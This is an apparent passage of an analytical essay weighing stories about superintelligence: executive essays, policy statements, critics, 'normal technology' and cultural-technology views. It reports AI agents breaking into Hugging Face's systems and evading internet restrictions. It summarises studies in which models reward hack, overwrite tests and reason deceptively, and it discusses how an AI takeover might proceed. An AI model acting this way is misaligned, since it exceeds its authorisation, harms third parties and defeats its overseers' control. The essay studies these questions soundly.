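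Barkett infers that the moves come at least partly from the position the two companies share, since rivals with such different leaders would be expected to sound different. This is plausible, but two essays can't establish it, and people without a company to promote make some of the same moves, as Good did in 1965 when he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. To show that the companies' position matters, someone would have to compare the executives' essays with essays on the same subject by academics and charities. Barkett also acknowledges that he has no evidence about readers, so he can show that the executives claim authority in their essays but not whether readers accept that claim.

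He thinks such essays make it hard to imagine other futures, including one in which companies develop AI at a different pace. Amodei has since written an essay proposing a different pace. A company's position may encourage its leader to treat progress as inevitable, but evidently doesn't force him to do so.

### From a one-sentence warning to official speeches

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

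On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". This was stronger than the original statement, whose signatories had said that both dangers deserved priority, not that they were equally large. Guterres was introducing a policy paper about false information and hatred online, so he used a warning about extinction to support action on a present harm. He also said he would favour an international AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. In October he appointed an advisory body on AI, which warned the following year that it was difficult "to decipher hype from reality".

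Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She called for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. In the same part of the speech, she offered European start-ups the use of the EU's supercomputers to train their models, a measure to speed up AI development in Europe.

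Within three and a half months, a one-sentence statement on a non-profit's website had reached two of the world's most prominent officials. Its effect on law is harder to identify. The Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and committees of the European Parliament had voted for rules on large general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, almost three weeks before the statement appeared. In December 2023, negotiators added stricter duties for the most powerful models. The statement may have helped persuade them, but so may ChatGPT, which they could all try for themselves.

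### "Super intelligence" in September 2026

By September 2026 the term "superintelligence" had entered official documents. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Days later Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

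The United States had also agreed with China on 25 September to hold regular talks about AI, including AI incidents, though the two governments had not agreed on what AI will become. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* gives the American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement a day later called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the American account, both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

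A government can adopt the vocabulary without accepting the story that made it famous. Bostrom used "superintelligence" in a book about how people might lose control of a machine. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and he had said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He seems to use the word to mean something very powerful that America should have first, which is closer to Andreessen's story than to Bostrom's.

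### Why similar wording doesn't prove influence

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines the assumptions of three rival camps in AI policy. It compares what one text from each camp says about the future, society, technology and how much people can still decide. *The Problem* (2025), by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, represents people who fear extinction. Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists, and DAIR's 2022 research philosophy represents critics of AI's present harms.

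Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the institute, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as more or less settled unless people do what they recommend. The institute expects extinction by default and says only an international "off switch" can prevent it. Andreessen expects abundance if regulators keep out of the way. DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless the communities it affects gain power over it, and it insists on their right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism, but that is a strange name for it, since all three believe people can change the outcome.

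They also describe similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which they interpret as reflecting a belief that more computing power leads steadily to more danger. But officials could have chosen that threshold because computing power is one of the few things about a model that a regulator can measure before anyone has used it.

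A law can come to resemble a manifesto in at least three ways. Officials may have taken the idea from the manifesto, both may have taken it from somewhere else, or both may have responded to the same events. Biden's order could not have drawn on *The Problem*, which appeared two years later. The institute had been making similar arguments for much longer, but that only shows that officials could have heard them.

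To prove that these stories influenced a policy, a researcher would need to find out who met the officials, compare drafts from before and after the meetings, and ask what the officials would otherwise have done. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and leave the question to future interview studies. Even a proven influence might not last. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

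### Do the companies benefit from the warnings?

Some critics think that AI companies encourage talk of superintelligence because it serves their interests. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) argued that the Singularity story helped to make corporations the highest authority over social life. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan says that executives who warn about a dangerous machine while building it present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. Investors may tolerate a company's losses if they believe it is building the last invention humanity will ever need, and the company can present going faster as the cautious choice if a less careful rival might build it first.

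O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI when the story of saving humanity conflicted with investors' interests. In November 2023 the non-profit board, which was supposed to put humanity's interests first, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the board was gone. O'Sullivan concludes that the company had never been about saving humanity. The episode does show that the board had little power over a company that depended on Microsoft's money and computers. It doesn't show what the employees believed, since some may have thought that Altman was the best person to build AGI safely.

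Companies have also supported regulation in general more than specific rules. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models. The following year OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

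The claim about light regulation is harder to defend. O'Sullivan himself says that Biden's order placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models, and that British and European officials also focused on advanced systems. If the companies were talking about superintelligence to avoid regulation, it made officials want to regulate them in particular. He could answer that rules about future models are less burdensome than rules about surveillance and working conditions today, but this depends on the distraction hypothesis, for which the evidence is weak.

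Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, is a difficult case for both sides. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. A chief executive who only wanted more investment would be unlikely to ask the industry to slow down. But Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting the evaluators, which doesn't require it to slow down. An agreed limit on speed could also protect the leading companies. Altman said he agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

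The pauses are better evidence than the essays because they delayed the companies' work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

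The pauses suggest that the warnings were not only marketing, since otherwise the companies would have kept talking about danger and released the models anyway. But the pauses don't prove that the companies' leaders were thinking about extinction. Even an executive who thought superintelligence was nonsense would have had reason to pause, because a company whose software has broken into somebody else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, and a US senator had already opened an investigation.

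The charge also doesn't fit many of the people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky and Coxon have no AI company to promote, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Companies may profit from a warning whoever gives it, as O'Sullivan could reply, but that doesn't show why people give it. It also doesn't show that the warning is wrong, since firms that sell flood barriers profit from accurate flood forecasts.

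### When the machines read the stories

Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about machines that deceive and overthrow their makers. If a model learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, warnings about takeover might make a takeover slightly more likely. This would be a performative expectation that works through the model rather than through investors or officials, and researchers can test it by changing the text a model is trained on.

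In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested whether language models would act on descriptions of AIs in their training text. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, without giving any examples of the chatbots' answers. When asked to reply as Pangolin, a model could do so in German. This worked only if the training text repeated each description in many different wordings, but famous stories are also retold many times.

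In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of bad behaviour could make it behave badly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test instead of fixing the program. The researchers generated one set of documents that said Claude often cheated this way and another that said it never did. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests in programming tasks. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the worst of this behaviour, though subtler effects sometimes remained.

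The most direct experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch so that they could control all the text about AI in the training data. They trained one model on ordinary text. For others, they removed most of the discussion of AI or added many documents about AIs that behaved badly or well. They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a harmful one.

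The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs to the training text raised this to about half, and removing most of the discussion of AI lowered it to about a third. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them.

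The bad examples therefore worsened the model's behaviour much less than the good examples improved it. A model that picked between two actions at random would also choose the harmful one half the time, so the increase is weak evidence that the stories gave the model bad intentions. The fall to 9 per cent is much harder to explain by chance. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from carrying out a plan over several days. Nobody has shown that stories about takeover caused any of the incidents of 2026.

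If the effect holds for larger models, people can keep publishing warnings. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can leave out some of the stories about treacherous machines or add many about trustworthy ones.

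## What critics say the stories leave out

Critics of these stories often object that they leave out people such as the workers who label the data or the officials who decide to use a faulty program. But an omission weakens a story only if adding the missing part would change its conclusion. For example, an engineer's prediction that a bridge will collapse is weaker if she leaves out that somebody replaced the cables last year, but not if she leaves out the bridge's colour.

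According to Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, the takeover story ignores what AI could do against other threats to humanity, such as new viruses, asteroids and climate change. These benefits change the conclusion only if they are large compared with the danger of a takeover. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid in the next century at about one in a million, so protection from asteroids is a tiny benefit. Engineered viruses are a far more serious threat, so ignoring AI's help against them could matter. But people may be able to design vaccines with AI that falls well short of superintelligence, in which case they would lose little from a ban on superintelligence.

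### The workers and infrastructure behind a system

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) examines a dozen popular ideas about AI and considers most of them misleading, including the idea that AI will soon belong to everyone. He argues that a large language model needs a global supply chain of people who collect, sort and label data and rate the model's answers. Companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries, and workers have to keep repeating it because the data go out of date. Rehak compares large models to nuclear power because only powerful organisations can run them and everyone else has to rent access.

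In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares AI companies to the traveller in the folk tale who claims to make soup from a stone, then asks the villagers for carrots and meat to improve it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* also asks whether the intelligence is in the model alone or in the whole arrangement of data centres, records and staff that makes it work.

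But something can depend on others and still be powerful. An army depends on farmers and truck drivers but can still conquer a country. The Kenyan workers' pay matters morally, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could take control.

An AI that killed everyone while people still ran the electricity grid would soon lose its power supply. It would first need robots to do their work, and robot factories take time to build and are hard to hide. *AI 2027* includes these robots, which is one reason its AI waits until 2030. Including this infrastructure in a story therefore makes a takeover slower and easier to notice, but not impossible.

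Energy use also complicates the hopeful story. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its AI had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. Rehak replies that cheaper cooling makes more data centres profitable, so total consumption can still rise. Economists call this the rebound effect. It usually cancels only part of a saving, but anyone who promises that AI will reduce emissions has to show that the energy saved will exceed the energy used by additional computing.

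### The people AI has already harmed

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag childcare-benefit claims that might be wrong, and a foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score. Officials made families repay tens of thousands of euros over small mistakes or none at all. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned. A harsh law and officials who disbelieved the parents also caused much of the harm.

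Rehak wants public debate to focus on cases like this one, along with surveillance, AI-generated fraud and military uses. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes the same complaint about Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell warns that people may hand critical tasks to powerful systems they can't control. According to Grba, he never acknowledges that organisations are already handing such tasks to flawed systems.

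The two dangers are compatible, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign that fear of one reduces concern about the other. The Dutch case may even support the takeover story, whose fifth premise is that people won't correct a machine in time. Dutch officials could have switched off a simple program on any day, but they kept using it for years because they trusted it. The omission is a bigger problem for Andreessen's promise that technology benefits everyone.

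### The organisations that decide

Rehak also objects to the sentence "AI takes people's jobs". Managers cut jobs, he says, and blaming the machine hides their role. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again. Philip Ball, in his essay for Prospect, thinks the story of inevitable progress serves the industry because it makes such decisions look like a law of nature.

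Competition limits how much any one manager can decide, as the Marxist account emphasises, but a law can bind all the competitors at once. Airlines would save money with one pilot in the cockpit, but regulators require two, so no airline loses business by paying for the second. Including the decision-makers in the story therefore changes its conclusion wherever a single rule can bind every rival, though much less when the rivals are governments.

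ITWeb compares talk of unstoppable AI to the millennium bug, a repairable fault that predictions of an apocalypse made look beyond human control. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because programmers knew what caused the bug and when it would take effect, while nobody has a list of faults to fix before superintelligence arrives. The warnings about the bug also helped to secure funding for the repairs.

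Hopeful stories omit a different kind of decision. Rehak gives three examples:

- A factory uses AI to predict when a machine will fail. Hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method.
- A school uses AI to help pupils learn. People agree on the goal but not on how much data the school may collect about children, or what teachers are for.
- A government uses AI to make better decisions. People disagree about what "better" means, so they would have to settle their political argument before the machine could start.

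He puts world hunger in the last group. A program can't determine whether rich countries should cancel debts, change trade treaties or give food away, or who should pay. But better technology sometimes makes a political choice easier. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, and countries that never agreed on a carbon tax installed them.

### One word for many abilities

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

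In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replies that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. The first claim is hard to deny, but the last assumes that the models' abilities will keep improving together, and they may not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

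Alexander's answer also doesn't address the point about experiments. A brilliant machine could design a better drug trial, but it couldn't find out in a week whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

A takeover would require several abilities, including hacking, persuasion, planning and managing factories. A system that excelled at three of these but failed at the fourth might not succeed, unless it could pay or trick people into doing the rest. Considering the abilities separately therefore lowers the estimated probability of a takeover, but it doesn't refute the story.

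### AI as normal technology

Stories about superintelligence usually go from a machine in a laboratory to a transformed world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these stories leave out most of what determines a technology's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

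Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law in which training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion again, because individuals have to learn the tool and then organisations and laws have to change around it, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

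Electricity shows why the last stage takes so long. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. Output per worker rose quickly only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Even small changes in habit can be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's slower "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began to select them automatically. Air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

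This account leads to predictions not found in the superintelligence story. A laboratory breakthrough should have little immediate effect on the economy. When supporters of *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They also expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

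There is already some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations cost the donor money, and this is the kind of result Narayanan and Kapoor expected not to see. They could answer that giving to charity isn't against a donor's interests, since many people are glad they gave.

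Their prediction that AI's effects would come slowly has done better. AI has increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software finished, and most companies still report no effect on profit. They also point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was very accurate about technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he conceded. Other forecasters expected AI to swing elections, which it doesn't seem to have done, and hardly anyone foresaw that people would become attached to chatbots.

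The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that reshaping the world's economy with a new technology takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime". Smartphones are a counterexample, because within about ten years of the iPhone's release in 2007, people in much of the world were using phones to shop, hail taxis and find partners.

A more serious objection is that AI companies use their own models. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise itself around a new model, but the company that trained the model can use it for research the same day. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop this self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, because a better design doesn't change a law or speed up an experiment. Narayanan qualified this in July 2026, writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something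 like recursive self-improvement makes future effects unlike past ones. He added that he wasn't very worried about this, since no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

That argument may be right about jobs but wrong about danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers even though nobody at Hugging Face had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that controlling AI without first aligning its goals didn't seem particularly hard. They can still say that OpenAI isolated its agents poorly and that ordinary security would have worked. But if controlling AI this way isn't hard, it is worrying that a leading company failed to do it.

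Other critics dispute the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, since a child also grows up gradually and is still a new person. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, observes that Narayanan himself foresees chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "normal" describes how people should treat AI, not how powerful it will be, which makes their claim easier to defend but means it rules out fewer outcomes.

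### Large models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi made their comparison of language models to libraries and markets part of a broader account in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), written with Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. While Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on how quickly AI spreads, Farrell and his colleagues ask what a large model is. They think the debate about intelligent agents starts from a mistake.

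These critics group language models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information others have gathered, and most do so by simplifying it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less tin without hearing about the mine. A tax office reduces a complicated life to a few boxes on a form. The price and the form both leave out a great deal, but they let millions of strangers coordinate. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of writing into something people can query.

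If this is right, the important conflicts will be over who controls the summary and who profits from it. Printing set authors against publishers, and AI has set authors against AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Farrell and colleagues also think models could make culture more uniform, because everyone draws on the same summary, or more varied, because people can find obscure ideas more easily. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. On this view, societies will probably also need new institutions, as they needed libel law and editors after printing.

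| | Superintelligence story | AI as normal technology | Cultural technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a large model is | An early form of an independent mind | A tool with very wide uses | A way to reuse what other people know |
| What follows a breakthrough | A transformed world within years | Decades of new products, habits and laws | Conflicts over who controls and profits from shared knowledge |
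| What would count against the account | Very capable AI, but only gradual change for decades | Rapid change across the economy soon after a breakthrough | Models that learn mainly from their own trials and find what nobody knew |

The cultural account would undermine the takeover story if a model could only repeat what people already know, but that no longer looks safe to assume. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by working with Claude, and others have since checked the proof independently. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a person took part and that the proof, like most, combines published ideas. Even so, a system can achieve a great deal by combining known ideas.

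### Views from outside Silicon Valley

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue that people in the English-speaking world usually picture intelligent machines as white. They examine robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures and film characters such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator and Alicia Vikander's android in *Ex Machina*. One reason they give is that most of the designers and film-makers are white. They also argue that racist habits of thought link intelligence and power with whiteness, and that a white robot servant lets white audiences imagine a life of leisure without the people of colour who have so often done the serving.

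In *Robots and Racism* (2018), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues showed people pictures of robots in different colours and asked what race the robots were. Most people chose a race, although they could have answered that the question didn't apply. White plastic alone is weak evidence that people see robots as having a race, since refrigerators are white too.

History from outside Europe is relevant to whether an AI could take control. In 2020 Kokotajlo cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as evidence that a small group with a modest technological lead can overthrow a large society. But most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital with Hernán Cortés were Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs, with their own reasons to fight. This suggests that an AI might need human allies, and that people already in conflict with one another would be the easiest to recruit.

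Grba thinks writers on AI safety treat human interests as the same everywhere. He notes that Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), proposes a basic "kindergarten ethics" for machines but says little about the political and economic reasons why people's goals conflict. This objection need not defeat the takeover argument, because almost everyone wants to live. It is much stronger against promises that an aligned superintelligence would give humanity what it wants, because the system's makers would have to decide whose wishes count.

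*Talking AI into being* (2022), by Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and as a race between nations, but they imagined it leading to very different societies.

Public opinion also differs between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. In a chapter of *Imagining AI* (2023), the philosopher Bing Song suggests that Chinese people fear AI less because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers don't set humanity above the rest of nature. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was 80 per cent in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Fast economic growth may matter more. The survey also leaves out many poor people, because Ipsos conducts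 it online.

These differences affect the takeover story mainly through the race between the United States and China. If Chinese leaders want useful products more than superintelligence, American officials who assume otherwise could start racing to build superintelligence when no other country is.

### Testing Rehak's claims

Some critics also leave things out. Rehak says that every existing AI system is "undoubtedly" narrow and that none has agency or can lie. Some of these claims follow from his definitions, and others depend on how the systems behave.

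He defines general AI as a system with motivation, consciousness and emotions, and calls everything else narrow. By that definition, a machine could do every office job and still be narrow. His examples of narrowness are also out of date. He wrote that a chess program can't generate images and that an image generator can't analyse statistics, but a single chatbot can now do both. His complaint that people call almost anything digital "AI" is better supported. A German parliamentary report found in 2022 that many supposed AI projects in public administration used ordinary software.

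Rehak says agency requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision, responsibility and an internal representation of the situation. Whether software can be conscious or responsible is a philosophical question that no hacking incident will settle, but researchers can investigate whether it represents its situation. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal record of the discs' positions, and when they altered the record, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This counts against Rehak's statement that such representations "are not present at all".

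Rehak attributes unexpected behaviour to complex randomness or error. That explanation fits a trading program that runs out of control, but it fits OpenAI's agents of July 2026 poorly, because random errors seldom lead hundreds of programs toward the same target. Asking what such a system is trying to achieve is a better way to predict what it will do next, whether or not it has intentions in his sense.

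Rehak's main practical point is that companies should answer for what their systems do, and it doesn't depend on any of this. The law already holds owners responsible for their dogs, even if dogs want things.

He also concludes that people should expect neither salvation nor extinction from AI. Like Newport's dismissal of superintelligence, this is a forecast about what engineers will achieve, which a definition of agency or intelligence can't establish.

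### Right about the direction

The philosopher Dan Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic, meaning one who accepts that AI has improved quickly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce machines far beyond the most capable people, and that those machines will transform the world soon afterwards. He thinks the believers are right about the direction of each change but probably wrong about its speed and scale.

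His evidence for the direction comes mostly from AI's capabilities. Besides the Riemann proof, he cites the thousands of unknown security flaws that AI found in widely used software during 2026. He also thinks the believers have forecast better than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. A single miss proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but the median expert has also underestimated progress on other tests.

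Williams disputes the predicted speed and scale of change. Like Thorstad, he begins by asking for unusually good evidence for such an unusual change. The most important factors the stories leave out support him, because the time needed to build power stations, run experiments and adopt the technology would delay the outcome without necessarily preventing it.

A forecast can get the direction right and still be of little use if its timing is wrong. Someone who predicted in 1905 that aeroplanes would carry thousands of passengers across the Atlantic by 1910 was right about the direction, but would have lost money building an airport for them. Williams's version is more useful because even his slower future is extraordinary. He told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time.

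He also says the strongest sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction, but that isn't quite true of Narayanan, whom he counts among the responsible sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, the second claim is wrong about direction as well.

Williams doesn't think any of the sceptics' reasons is conclusive, so he wants governments to take seriously the possibility that the believers are right. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Some precautions make sense either way. Better computer security, for example, would protect a hospital from criminals who use AI and from AI agents that escape a test.
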